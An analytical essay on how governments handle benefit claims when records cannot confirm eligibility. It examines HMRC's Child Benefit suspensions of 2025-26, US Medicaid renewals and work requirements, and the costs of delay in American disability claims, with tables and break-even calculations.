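HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August and opened them faster from mid-September. The National Audit Office published weekly counts of new enquiries, open enquiries and calls from claimants. The change in open enquiries implies roughly how many HMRC closed.

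| Week beginning | Opened | Closed (implied) | Still open | Calls handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 268 | 47 | 1,755 | 141 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 306 | 5,252 | 403 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 185 | 12,507 | 1,486 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 321 | 21,769 | 2,798 |
| 27 October | 743 | 2,508 | 20,004 | 3,205 |
| 3 November | 0 | 4,989 | 15,015 | 2,803 |

Some of the backlog was unavoidable because claimants had a month to reply. But HMRC had opened nearly 6,000 enquiries at least four weeks before 26 October, and by that date it had closed fewer than 1,700 in total. It became aware of the problem in mid-October, when calls increased and MPs and journalists began to ask questions. By February 2026 it had handled over 22,500 calls about 23,794 enquiries.

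At the end of October HMRC stopped opening cases. It trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, and as a result automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also set up a team to take calls and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The number of cases closed rose from about 300 a week to about 5,000.

Staff could close cases this quickly largely because they asked for less proof. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone option probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some ineligible people may have had their payments restored. Saketos and colleagues' queueing rule also trades accuracy for speed by allowing more mistakes as the queue grows, but HMRC made that trade in a hurry, after it had stopped the payments.

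HMRC had completed 76 per cent of the enquiries about eligible people by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. The remaining 7 per cent, about 1,000 families, had by then been under enquiry for at least two months, because HMRC had opened all these cases by October. The most direct measure of the harm would have been the average time that an eligible family went without money, but nobody knows this because HMRC has no data on how long it took to reinstate payments.

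HMRC points instead to low numbers of complaints and to the compensation it has paid, which by April 2026 totalled £3,200 for 51 people, or about £63 each. These are weak substitutes, because HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and a parent who had just spent weeks collecting documents for HMRC might not want to start another claim.

### Why the pilot and the rollout are hard to compare

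| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed after a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the first rollout, 14,156 people, or 59 per cent of those investigated, lost their payments for a time before being confirmed as eligible or cleared after the payroll check. When the National Audit Office published its findings, it said that over 8,000 eligible claimants had been affected. That figure appears to leave out the 5,327 people cleared after the payroll check.

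The published figures do not separate the possible causes of the fall from 54 to 38 per cent, so the fall does not measure how much worse HMRC's targeting became. Moving the payroll check can't explain the fall, because both percentages count the people removed by that check. (HMRC's own figure of 61 per cent for the pilot leaves them out.) The standard of proof had also changed. The simplified payroll check was less rigorous than the original and tended to favour the claimant, and the telephone option had not existed in the pilot. HMRC attributes the lower rate to the telephone option. The five-year search is another plausible cause, since it would have brought in more people who had lived in the UK all along or had returned.

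Figures released during the rollout were even more misleading. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that 71 per cent of the claimants had proved eligible and about 5 per cent ineligible. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, called this "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks expected the ineligible share to settle between 30 and 50 per cent, and it did. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a March letter from Marks, explains that the earlier counts had wrongly included cases that HMRC had screened but never opened.

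Even the corrected figures understated ineligibility at first. In a later letter, Marks (2026) gives the share of closed cases that were ineligible as 8 per cent in December, 41 per cent in February and 39 per cent in July. Eligible people have a reason to answer quickly, and HMRC can close their cases as soon as they do. People who have moved abroad often don't answer at all, so their cases stay open until HMRC stops waiting. HMRC's officials had overestimated the share. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report from mid-November in which they still expected about 64 per cent to be ineligible.

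### Northern Ireland

The travel records were least reliable for people in Northern Ireland. There are no routine passport checks on the land border with the Republic of Ireland, and many people in the north use Dublin airport. The Detail describes a mother in Belfast who flew from the city to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had a record of her leaving the UK but not of her return, so HMRC stopped her benefit.

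HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland, and Marks reports that 744 of them, or 90 per cent, were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. That explanation is doubtful, because 90 per cent of 140 is 126 eligible people, compared with about 65 at the pilot's average rate. A difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The pattern may have been weaker in the pilot, which searched a shorter period, but it's at least as likely that nobody counted Northern Ireland separately.

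As with the dark traffic lights, a single cause made many cases uncertain at once, so a larger sample alone would not have removed the error. HMRC now excludes from the checks people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic. It had also excluded those who travelled elsewhere, but brought them back in April 2026 after finding that their rate of ineligibility was similar to that in the rest of the UK. The mother in Belfast flew directly to Italy, so the remaining exclusion would apparently not cover her, but she would now have a chance to explain before her payments stopped.

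### The redesign of March 2026

When HMRC started again in March 2026, it kept paying people while it asked them for evidence. It suspends payment only if the claimant hasn't replied after a month, and then allows another month before deciding whether to end the claim. HMRC again does the payroll check before sending any letter. It also removes cases in which the child was born after the absence, and the Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. Claimants must supply two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April they have been able to send it online.

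Much of the public criticism concerned the payroll check. Hillier, quoted in the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, called dropping it a "costly error". Yet dropping it accounts for only 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible people whose payments HMRC suspended. The check doesn't cover self-employed people or help parents who have no job. If HMRC had restored it but kept suspending payments before asking, thousands of eligible families would still have lost their payments for a time. In the pilot, HMRC ran the check early and still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people, 39 per cent of those questioned. The month's notice protects eligible people when no record can confirm their eligibility, provided they see the letter and reply.

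The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said in March 2026 that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it used data analytics appropriately against fraud. The committee then opened an inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and invited written evidence until 3 July. It does not appear to have published its conclusions. In Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised the pilot as "an innovative, data-led intervention" but was more cautious about the rollout.

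### What a month's notice costs

The National Audit Office doesn't estimate how much money HMRC would have lost by giving notice in the first rollout. The estimate below is a new calculation from its figures. The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children. At the 2026-27 rates of £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child, which are slightly higher than the rates in autumn 2025, such a family receives about £39.50 a week. Four weeks of benefit comes to £158. For the 9,010 people whom HMRC found ineligible, the total is

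9,010 × £158 ≈ £1.4 million.

This is about 2.4 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. The loss would be smaller if HMRC recovered some of the money, and larger if staff took longer to decide about people who replied. Even if every ineligible claimant had received another 20 weeks of payments, the cost would have been about £7 million.

Giving notice costs so little because HMRC expects the savings from each stopped claim to last for years. It based its £60 million savings estimate on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 per claim, which is about three years of payments to an average family. Four weeks of notice reduces that only slightly.

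Repairing the rollout may have cost much more. If HMRC is right that the telephone option caused the lower rate of ineligibility, and that the true rate was still 54 per cent, it wrongly cleared about 3,800 people and gave up about £24 million in savings, at £6,300 each. This estimate is probably too high, since the five-year search must explain some of the difference. But even if the loss was only a tenth of that, HMRC lost more by lowering the standard of proof than it would have lost by giving everyone a month's notice.

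### The case for suspending first

HMRC justified stopping the payments at once by telling the National Audit Office that it did the same in similar small-scale checks, and that the legislation allows a suspension when eligibility is in question, though some benefits come with a legal duty to keep paying. It also thought the pilot's high rate of ineligibility confirmed that the approach was right. According to the internal report obtained by The Detail, a suspension also protects public funds and prompts people to get in touch.

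The argument from the pilot's results is stronger than HMRC's critics tend to allow. Suppose that delaying a pound to an eligible family does harm worth *c* pounds, even though HMRC pays it later, and that a pound paid to an ineligible family is lost. If a share *p* of the people questioned is ineligible, suspending first saves *p* for each pound at stake and does (1 − *p*) × *c* of harm. It is better than asking first only if

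*c* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Stage | Ineligible share of settled enquiries | Suspending first is better if delaying £1 does less harm than |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61% | £1.59 |
| First rollout | 39% | £0.64 |
| Second rollout, to July 2026 | Almost half | Just under £1 |

A pound paid late may do only a few pence of harm to a comfortable family, but it could do more than a pound's worth to a family that has to borrow or miss the rent. HMRC could therefore reasonably have believed during the pilot that suspending payments first did less harm overall. That argument was much weaker in the first rollout, but HMRC kept the same default without working out how the change in its checks would affect the case for it. If HMRC can recover half of what it overpays, each limit in the table also falls by half.

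HMRC seems to have treated *c* as close to zero. Before the rollout it assessed the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden", and compared this favourably with asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. It could also have kept paying the same 23,794 people while it questioned them, as it does now.

Small-scale checks also stop being a valid comparison once there is a queue. HMRC opened an average of about 85 enquiries a week in the pilot, and more than 60 times as many at the peak of the rollout. Stopping payments by default may do serious damage when 20,000 other people are waiting, even if it is tolerable when staff can restore a payment within days.

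Suspending payment is probably most effective at prompting replies from people who need the money and live at the address HMRC holds, and they are the people most likely to be eligible. Someone who has emigrated may never see the letter or may have nothing useful to say in reply. The redesigned process still suspends payment after a month without a reply, so asking first only delays this advantage.

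No experiment has compared the two approaches. At the end of October 2025 HMRC opened about 370 enquiries without suspending anyone, but it also checked payroll records first and used a shorter letter, and the National Audit Office gives no separate results for these enquiries. The second rollout changed how cases were selected as well as whether HMRC stopped payment before asking, so its higher rate of ineligibility isn't evidence that asking first works better. However, the rollout does show that HMRC can still find ineligible people while giving them notice.

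### Limiting the number of new cases

HMRC also limited new enquiries to 50 a week from March 2026 and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff called claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters.

HMRC can set a limit like this because a family's payments continue while its match is unopened, with public funds bearing the cost of the delay. If 38 per cent of the matched families are ineligible, each unopened match costs an average of about £15 a week in wrong payments. HMRC had 14,666 matches left when it stopped opening cases at the end of October. On these assumptions, leaving them until March would have cost nearly £4 million, more than twice the cost of giving everyone in the first rollout a month's notice.

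A limit of 100 enquiries a week was useful for testing the new process but far too low for the programme HMRC had planned. At that rate, the leftover matches alone would take almost three years. HMRC originally forecast savings of £366 million over five years, assuming it would find about 75,000 ineligible claims. If half of its enquiries lead to one, it needs to open nearly 580 a week to reach that total.

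By 27 July 2026, according to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process. At 100 a week it would have opened only about 1,800, so it must have raised the rate considerably. It had closed about 650, leaving a backlog of about 3,450. This should do less harm than the 2025 backlog, because everyone in it had at least a month's notice, during which payments continued. But Marks doesn't say how many people's payments HMRC has since suspended, or how long those who replied have been waiting for a decision.

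Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350 million the government had counted on. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period for absences. This time it plans to exclude absences from before the claimant's award began, and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same risk.

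## When records cannot confirm eligibility: Medicaid renewals and work requirements

People in the United States can lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, even when no record suggests that they are ineligible. When HMRC stopped Child Benefit, by contrast, a travel record suggested that the family had left the country. States run Medicaid under federal rules, and the federal government pays most of the cost. Coverage lasts for a fixed period, usually twelve months, after which the state must check whether the person still qualifies. If the state's records can't confirm this and the person doesn't answer a letter, the coverage ends.

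### How a state renews coverage

Some weeks before the period ends, the state's software looks the person up in data the agency holds or can obtain, such as employers' wage reports, unemployment payments and food assistance files. If these show that she still qualifies, the state renews her coverage and tells her so, without her having to do anything. This is *automatic renewal*, which Medicaid officials call "ex parte" renewal.

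If the records cannot confirm eligibility, the state sends the enrollee a form and asks for proof, such as payslips. She has at least 30 days to reply. Her coverage continues during that time and while an official reviews a reply that arrived by the deadline. If she sends nothing, the state ends her coverage. This is a *procedural termination*, meaning that she loses coverage over missing paperwork without anyone having found her ineligible.

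Suppose a Medicaid enrollee cleans houses for several families who pay her in cash. Her income isn't in the wage reports, so the software correctly leaves her eligibility undecided. If she has moved and the renewal form goes to her old address, she ends up uninsured, just as she would if the records had shown a salary of $90,000. The state changes her status from "not confirmed" to "not eligible" after learning only that she didn't reply.

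Her failure to return the form is evidence that she is ineligible, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who get the form are still eligible, and that 70 per cent of the eligible and 30 per cent of the ineligible return it. Then 24 eligible people and 14 ineligible people do not return it, so the chance that someone in this group is eligible is 63 per cent, down from 80. In the housing benefit example, the agency should have refused only people whose chance was below about 8 per cent.

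Federal rules slightly reduce the harm from a procedural termination. For 90 days afterwards, most people can still send in the renewal form without reapplying. Medicaid can also pay medical bills from up to three months before an application, but from January 2027 this period falls to one month for the working-age adults discussed below, which will make gaps in their coverage harder to fill retroactively.

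### What happened after 2023

During the pandemic, the default was instead to keep people covered. From March 2020, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid, even those who didn't return a form. That protection ended in spring 2023, and states began checking everyone's eligibility again, a process known as the "unwinding".

KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted more than 25 million people who lost coverage by September 2024, about 31 per cent of those whose renewals the states had completed. Of those who lost coverage, 69 per cent lost it for procedural reasons. Nobody knows how many of those people still qualified. Some had probably found jobs with insurance and didn't return the form. Before the unwinding, the federal health department had projected that 15 million people would lose coverage and that 6.8 million of them, or 45 per cent,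 would still be eligible.

### Automatic renewal in four states

To reduce procedural terminations, the federal government worked with state agencies in California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin to renew more people automatically. Pamela Herd, Donald Moynihan and three colleagues evaluated the results in *Health Affairs*. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025), automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points, renewals of all kinds rose by 7.7 points, and procedural denials fell by just over 8 points.

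Out of 1,000 people due for renewal, states renewed 216 more automatically from data, but only 77 more kept their coverage. The other 139 would have returned the form and kept their coverage anyway, so automatic renewal spared them the paperwork and spared officials the work of reading it.

The ratio of the two figures also gives an idea of how badly the form works. If the extra renewals all came from people newly renewed from data, 77 of those 216 people, more than a third, would have lost coverage if the state had sent them a form, even though it could confirm their eligibility without asking them anything.

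Counts of renewals can't show whether the people renewed were eligible. Wage reports are often months old, so a state may renew someone in June based on her winter earnings even though she got a much better-paid job in April. If sent a form instead, some people like her would have ignored it and lost coverage they no longer qualified for. The extra 7.7 points may therefore include some ineligible people, and finding out how many would require checking a random sample of automatic renewals. The result may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Herd and colleagues identify the federal help as a key reason for it, and a state working alone with an old computer system might achieve less.

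### A requirement that records often can't confirm

In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that requires many adults to work, study or volunteer to receive Medicaid. The requirement covers people aged 19 to 64 who qualify through Medicaid's expansion to adults with slightly higher incomes, about 20 million of the roughly 82 million people on Medicaid. KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026) counts 44 states, including the District of Columbia, where the requirement applies. It begins on 1 January 2027 unless a state starts earlier. The law also makes these adults renew their coverage every six months instead of every twelve.

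In June, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, set out the details in *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). A person must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or combine these activities. An income of $580 a month also meets the requirement, because that is what 80 hours at the federal minimum wage would pay. The rule exempts groups including pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or under, and people who are "medically frail".

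A federal bulletin requires states to check their own data first and lets them ask for documents only if reliable data can't settle the matter, according to *CMCS Issues CIB Summarizing Community Engagement Statutory Requirements*, a summary by NASDDDS, an association of state disability agencies. This works well for employees, because a payroll record showing $580 is enough. CMS calculates that a worker at the 25th percentile of wages earns that in about 27 hours. But CMS acknowledges that Medicaid's administrative data don't currently record whether someone works, studies, is disabled or cares for a relative. A man who looks after his disabled brother may therefore be exempt even though no file proves it.

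The definition of medical frailty is also unsettled. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, reported that a federal judge in Boston struck down the CMS rule's definition on 29 October 2026. States were due to start using it two months later.

When a state can't confirm that someone meets the requirement, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply. People already on Medicaid stay covered during that time, much as British parents keep their benefit during HMRC's new one-month notice period. New applicants have no coverage to continue, so the same delay leaves them uninsured. States normally have 45 days to decide most applications, but CMS lets them take longer if the 30-day notice causes the delay.

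### Nebraska's first months

Nebraska started eight months early. It applied the requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members from 1 July. Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), written by Joan Alker, who directs that research centre and opposes the policy, analyses the state's first figures:

| Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|
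| Lost or were refused coverage, with a recorded reason connected to the requirement | At least 1,090 people |
| Share of losses at renewal recorded as failure to provide requested information | 92% |
| Share of clearly reported refusals of applicants that were procedural | 84% |
| Applicants turned down for "any other reason" | 4,434 people |
| Renewed because they met the activity requirement | 2,449 people |
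| Share of those 2,449 who met it through income | 97% |

Of those who kept coverage, 61 per cent were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. Alker thinks the state probably confirmed many of the 2,449 from income data, but couldn't tell how many had to send proof, so the automatic check's performance is uncertain. The check succeeded if it spared 2,000 people a form, but if that many had to send in payslips, it left nearly every case undecided.

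The largest group in the table is the 4,434 applicants turned down for "any other reason," about four times the 1,090. Some of them may also have failed over paperwork. Until Nebraska explains the category, it is unclear whether the requirement has kept out about a thousand people or several thousand.

The 92 per cent figure reflects what the state didn't receive, so it doesn't show how many of these people were working or exempt. Many people will still take it as evidence that the state is removing people who work. *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*, Phil Galewitz's article for CBS News, presents the state's experience in roughly that way. Some of these people were surely working or exempt, but others may have had no job and no exemption, and saw no point in replying. A state that ends coverage when people don't reply never has to find out which they were,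 so its records can't show afterwards how many were eligible.

*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that shortly after Eli McCreary of Omaha learned he had kidney cancer, a hospital told him he had lost his Medicaid. Going without coverage while a case is unresolved harms a patient like McCreary far more than the average enrollee. Health clinics and groups that represent poor Nebraskans described many other problems with the rollout.

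### How many people the government expects to lose coverage

CMS projects that the requirement will remove about 15 per cent of the adults in the expansion group. It starts with people who have one of the main exemptions or a short-term hardship, then applies two rates of loss.

| Step | People out of every 100 |
|---|---|
| Exempt, or excused for short-term hardship | 26 |
| Subject to the requirement | 74 |
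| Lose coverage because they don't meet it (12% of the 74) | About 9 |
| Lose coverage through paperwork, though they meet it or are exempt | About 6 |
| Total losing coverage | About 15 |

The 6 is the 15 minus the 9. CMS doesn't state it, but it fits the 7 per cent rate of paperwork losses that CMS applies to people who comply or are exempt. Based on CMS's estimates, then, about two in five of those who lose coverage will be legally entitled to keep it. CMS expects enrolment to be 3.1 to 3.3 million lower in each full year, so this is about 1.3 million people.

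The 7 per cent rests on the experience since the unwinding. At annual renewals about 12 per cent of people recently lost coverage for procedural reasons, and CMS assumes that roughly half of them, about 5.5 per cent of everyone due for renewal, were still eligible. Checking people more often gives them more chances to fail. If each check wrongly removes a share *r* of eligible people, then *n* checks a year remove

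1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* at 5.5 per cent, one check removes 5.5 per cent, two remove about 11 per cent and four about 20 per cent. CMS uses 12 per cent for states that check twice a year and 20 per cent for states that check quarterly. It then halves the result, reasoning that many of these people would have lost coverage at an ordinary renewal anyway. The 6 points are therefore only the additional paperwork losses.

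The formula probably exaggerates the effect of frequent checks, because people who miss one letter are likely to miss the next. Even so, a state that doubles the number of checks at the same error rate will remove more eligible people. To keep removals from rising, it would have to confirm many more eligible people automatically.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), a reprint of Pradhan's article. The CMS figure is not directly comparable because it counts people who leave Medicaid, whether or not they find other insurance. Some will find it, which makes the difference between the two figures more striking.

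### Why the government asks for proof

One of the government's stated aims is to "reduce improper enrollment" (CMS, 2025). CMS points out that people enrolled fraudulently are unlikely to send documents, so a request for proof can remove them even when no database could. This is an advantage over relying on records alone. It is also why coverage can't continue indefinitely when someone doesn't reply, since people who knew they were ineligible could then stay enrolled by ignoring the request.

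Covering ineligible people is also expensive. Medicaid spends about $200 billion a year on the roughly 20 million adults in the expansion group, or about $10,000 each. Most states pay private insurers a fixed monthly fee for each member, so a state may keep paying for someone who has moved to another state and never sees a doctor. Six months of coverage for one ineligible adult costs about $5,000, and the federal government pays 90 per cent of that for most of this group.

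CMS publishes yearly estimates of improper Medicaid payments, which include payments for people who weren't eligible, but it gives no such figure in its analysis of the work requirement. It expects the requirement to cut federal spending by $350 billion over ten years and state spending by $42 billion, but these savings include money not spent on eligible people who lose coverage. CMS assumes everyone who leaves Medicaid would have cost the average amount, so if two in five of them meet the requirement or are exempt, about $140 billion of the federal savings comes from not covering eligible people.

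The break-even calculation used for Child Benefit also applies here. If half the people who don't reply are ineligible, as CMS assumes for ordinary renewals, ending their coverage does less harm than continuing it only if eligible people lose less than a dollar of benefit for each dollar the government saves. Using data from Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid places, the economists Amy Finkelstein, Nathaniel Hendren and Erzo Luttmer estimated in 2019 that coverage was worth between about 50 cents and $1.20 to recipients for each dollar spent. On those figures, it is a close call whether ending coverage when people don't reply does less harm than continuing it.

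That is a better case for the policy than its critics usually allow, but it depends on two weak assumptions. The figure of one half is a guess about who doesn't respond. The calculation also assumes that the state can only end coverage or renew it, when it could telephone people or search another database for far less than $5,000. Such a check would pay for itself if it changed only a few decisions.

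CMS also argues that work improves people's health and makes them less dependent, and it values the extra work at about $52 billion a year after costs, a figure that looks unreliable. CMS assumes that around 80 per cent of people will meet the requirement, notes that at least half of able-bodied adults on Medicaid don't work, and counts the difference as new activity. But it took the 80 per cent largely from survey data on what people were already doing. More direct evidence comes from Arkansas, which ended coverage for about 18,000 people under a similar requirement in 2018. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard found no rise in employment there. More than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already seemed to comply or to qualify for an exemption.

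### Errors in the software

In the cases so far, the software was right to abstain and the harm came from what the state did next, but sometimes the software itself is at fault. In their July report *'I just wanted to give up'*, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) describe a history of errors in the computer systems that decide Medicaid eligibility, which states now have to alter for the new law. They interviewed Marie Noon of Brighton, Michigan, who qualified for Medicaid but was refused in 2025 because of an error in the state's system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte. The state took months to reverse the decision. Noon used to manage a bank and is good with computers, but she still felt like giving up several times.

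Tennessee had similar trouble with another Deloitte system. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended coverage for thousands of people, partly because of defects in the software.

In 2023, CMS found a more widespread fault in the renewal software of about 30 states, which tried to renew a whole household at once. If the software couldn't confirm one parent's income, it sent the family a form, and if nobody returned the form, the state removed the children as well. Children qualify at higher incomes than adults do, so the records often showed that they were still eligible. The software should have renewed them even when there was good reason not to renew the parent. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, got their coverage back.

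The work requirement will put these systems under more strain. CMS (2026) announced $200 million in federal grants and more than $600 million in support from technology companies to help states update them. Anna Sever of Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run Medicaid, told the Associated Press that many states were ready but that some still relied on decades-old systems. The AP report, published by ABC News as *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), also describes a drop in food assistance as states tightened that program's work rules under the same law. In Arizona, the number of recipients fell by about half between June 2025 and August 2026, which state officials blamed on the state's difficulty putting the new requirements in place.

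### Testing the system without ending coverage

On 13 November 2026 CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. A state that takes it must still assess whether people meet the work requirement, but won't refuse or remove anyone solely for failing to meet it. Software engineers do something similar in what they call shadow mode, where they run a new system on real cases and study its results but still act on the old rules. If the software can't find a man's wages in February, he keeps his insurance and the state learns that its data are incomplete.

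CMS advised states to use the time to test how their systems handle missing, outdated and conflicting information. *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, explains that the option also covers people who send no paperwork, provided they qualify in every other respect. The Center, a research and advocacy group that wants Congress to repeal the requirement, adds that states won't face penalties for errors related to the requirement during the period. States can apply the protection to renewals begun as late as 30 June, so some people will presumably stay covered until their next renewal at the end of 2027.

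States have until 11 December 2026 to choose whether to delay enforcing the work requirement. By 20 November, four states, including Connecticut and California, had said they would delay (Casolo 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). A few days later, the Associated Press put the number at about a dozen. Iowa declined the extra time and was due to start enforcement on 1 December.

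If every state took the option, it would cost roughly $15 billion to $20 billion, judging by the savings CMS expects from a full year of enforcement. About two-fifths of that would cover people who meet the requirement or are exempt. The rest would cover people who don't meet it, including some the state already knows are ineligible for that reason. A narrower option could have protected only people whose status was uncertain, but states would then have had to rely on untested software to identify them.

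The protection can also fail if people don't know about it. States must keep sending notices about the work requirement, and most won't have time to rewrite them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities fears that people will read that they must work 80 hours a month, conclude that they don't qualify and never apply or renew. It recommends a cover sheet explaining that coverage can continue for now.

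Even a well-run trial will show a state only how many people its data can confirm, not how many of the others meet the requirement, because those who don't reply keep their coverage and nobody investigates further. Replies during the trial may also be a poor guide to replies later, when people who don't respond will again lose their insurance. A state could learn much more by telephoning a random sample of the people it couldn't confirm. If 400 of them answered, it would know the share who were working or exempt to within about five percentage points, though the people who never answer the phone may be the same ones who never return the form.

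## What waiting for a decision costs: American disability and veterans' claims

The housing benefit example used an invented holding cost of 15 units a week, and HMRC had no data from which to estimate a real one. Better evidence comes from American disability benefits, where people can wait years for a decision and researchers can match their claims with records of earnings, bankruptcies and deaths.

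The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two such benefits, Disability Insurance for people with a work record and Supplemental Security Income for people with little money. To qualify for either, an adult must have a condition that rules out substantial work and will last at least a year or is likely to be fatal. An examiner in a state office makes the first decision. An applicant who disagrees can usually ask for a review by a second examiner, then a hearing before a judge, and then a review by SSA's Appeals Council. She receives nothing until she wins, apart from provisional payments in some severe cases. If she wins, SSA may also give her back payments. While she waits, she must keep her earnings low, because SSA would treat earnings above a set amount ($1,260 a month for most applicants in 2020) as proof that she can work.

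### Deaths and bankruptcies during appeals

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Social Security Disability* (2020) that 109,725 people died between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their appeal against a refusal. That is about 1.2 per cent of some 9 million appeals. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people went bankrupt while they waited, or 1.3 per cent of those who appealed. The median time from application to the end of the appeal rose from 561 days for people who applied in 2010 to 839 days for those who applied in 2015, after the recession had brought a surge of claims.

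People apply for disability benefits because they are seriously ill, and some who died while waiting would have died however quickly SSA paid them. GAO had no information on causes of death, so it could not tell how many of these deaths the wait caused. It cites SSA's actuaries, who found that people waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population, after allowing for age and sex. People whom SSA had recently approved died almost four times as often as those still waiting, largely because examiners tend to approve the sickest applicants first.

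GAO also found that more people died waiting when waits were longer. Of those who applied in 2011 and appealed, 1.04 per cent died before a final decision, and their median wait was 572 days. For 2015 the figures were 1.57 per cent and 839 days. But people who wait longer have more time to die of any cause. If the daily risk of death had stayed the same, a wait 47 per cent longer would have raised the share from 1.04 to about 1.53 per cent, so nearly all of the increase could have happened even if waiting harmed nobody's health. This estimate is rough because it relies on medians. The annual death rate among people with pending appeals did rise, from 0.52 per cent in 2011 to 0.72 per cent in 2018, but GAO did not adjust that rate for the ageing of applicants.

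The delay harmed some of these applicants even if it caused none of their deaths. SSA eventually approved 49 per cent of the people whose appeals had ended. If the same share of those who died were entitled to benefits, about 54,000 people died before SSA agreed to pay them. Their families could try to claim the unpaid benefits, but the money came too late to pay for the applicants' own rent or care.

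The bankruptcies are just as hard to interpret. SSA later approved 45 per cent of the people who went bankrupt while waiting and refused 51 per cent. In the same six years, another 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before applying and 90,000 after their final decision. Lost wages and medical bills from a serious illness can bankrupt someone at any of these stages, and GAO did not try to isolate the effect of delay.

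### Fast and slow examiners

To isolate the effect of delay, a researcher needs applicants who waited for different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their health. Simply comparing short waits with long ones is unreliable. Examiners decide the most severe cases quickly, so people with short waits may work less afterwards because they are sicker. Applicants who are keen to work may also drop their claims early, which shortens their waits and makes delay look more harmful than it is.

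Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, got around this by using the way SSA's state offices assign cases. Within an office, chance largely determines which examiner gets which applicant among those with the same broad type of condition. The average examiner took about three months over a case, but the slow ones (at the 90th percentile) averaged 1.9 months more than the fast ones (at the 10th). Differences between offices and caseloads explained part of that gap, but a good deal remained after the researchers adjusted for them. Slow examiners were no more or less likely to approve a claim. Applicants assigned to slow examiners were therefore much like those assigned to fast ones, except that they waited longer.

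The researchers used just over a million people whose first decision came in 2005 and followed their earnings until 2011. They measured each examiner's speed on other people's cases, so that an applicant's own complications could not affect the measure. Then, in essence, they calculated

effect of one month's delay = difference in later employment ÷ difference in waiting time.

When an examiner took a month longer on average, applicants waited about 0.53 months longer for their final decision. Each month of waiting lowered the share of applicants in work three years later, defined as earning at least $1,000 in a year, by 0.47 percentage points. This implies that having an examiner who was a month slower reduced an applicant's chance of being in work by about 0.25 percentage points. Only 24 per cent of applicants were in work at that stage.

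| Applicants | Years after first decision | Fall in employment per month of delay | Fall in annual earnings per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0.47 points | $133 |
| Approved at the first decision | 2 | 0.44 points | $167 |
| Refused in the end | 3 | 0.28 points | $45 |

The estimates in the last row are imprecise, and the true effect behind the $45 figure could easily be zero. For applicants as a whole, the effects had roughly halved by the sixth year, and the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant. Among people approved at the first decision, the effect on employment lasted all six years.

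Disability Insurance payments cannot begin until five months after the disability started, and the applicant must not do substantial work during those months. Approval in the third month doesn't free her to work any sooner, so a delay within the five months should do no harm. Autor and colleagues found no significant effect from such delays, while each month of delay after the fifth month reduced employment two years later by 0.53 points. This suggests that the wait itself caused the damage, because any other harm from slow examiners would probably have shown up in both periods.

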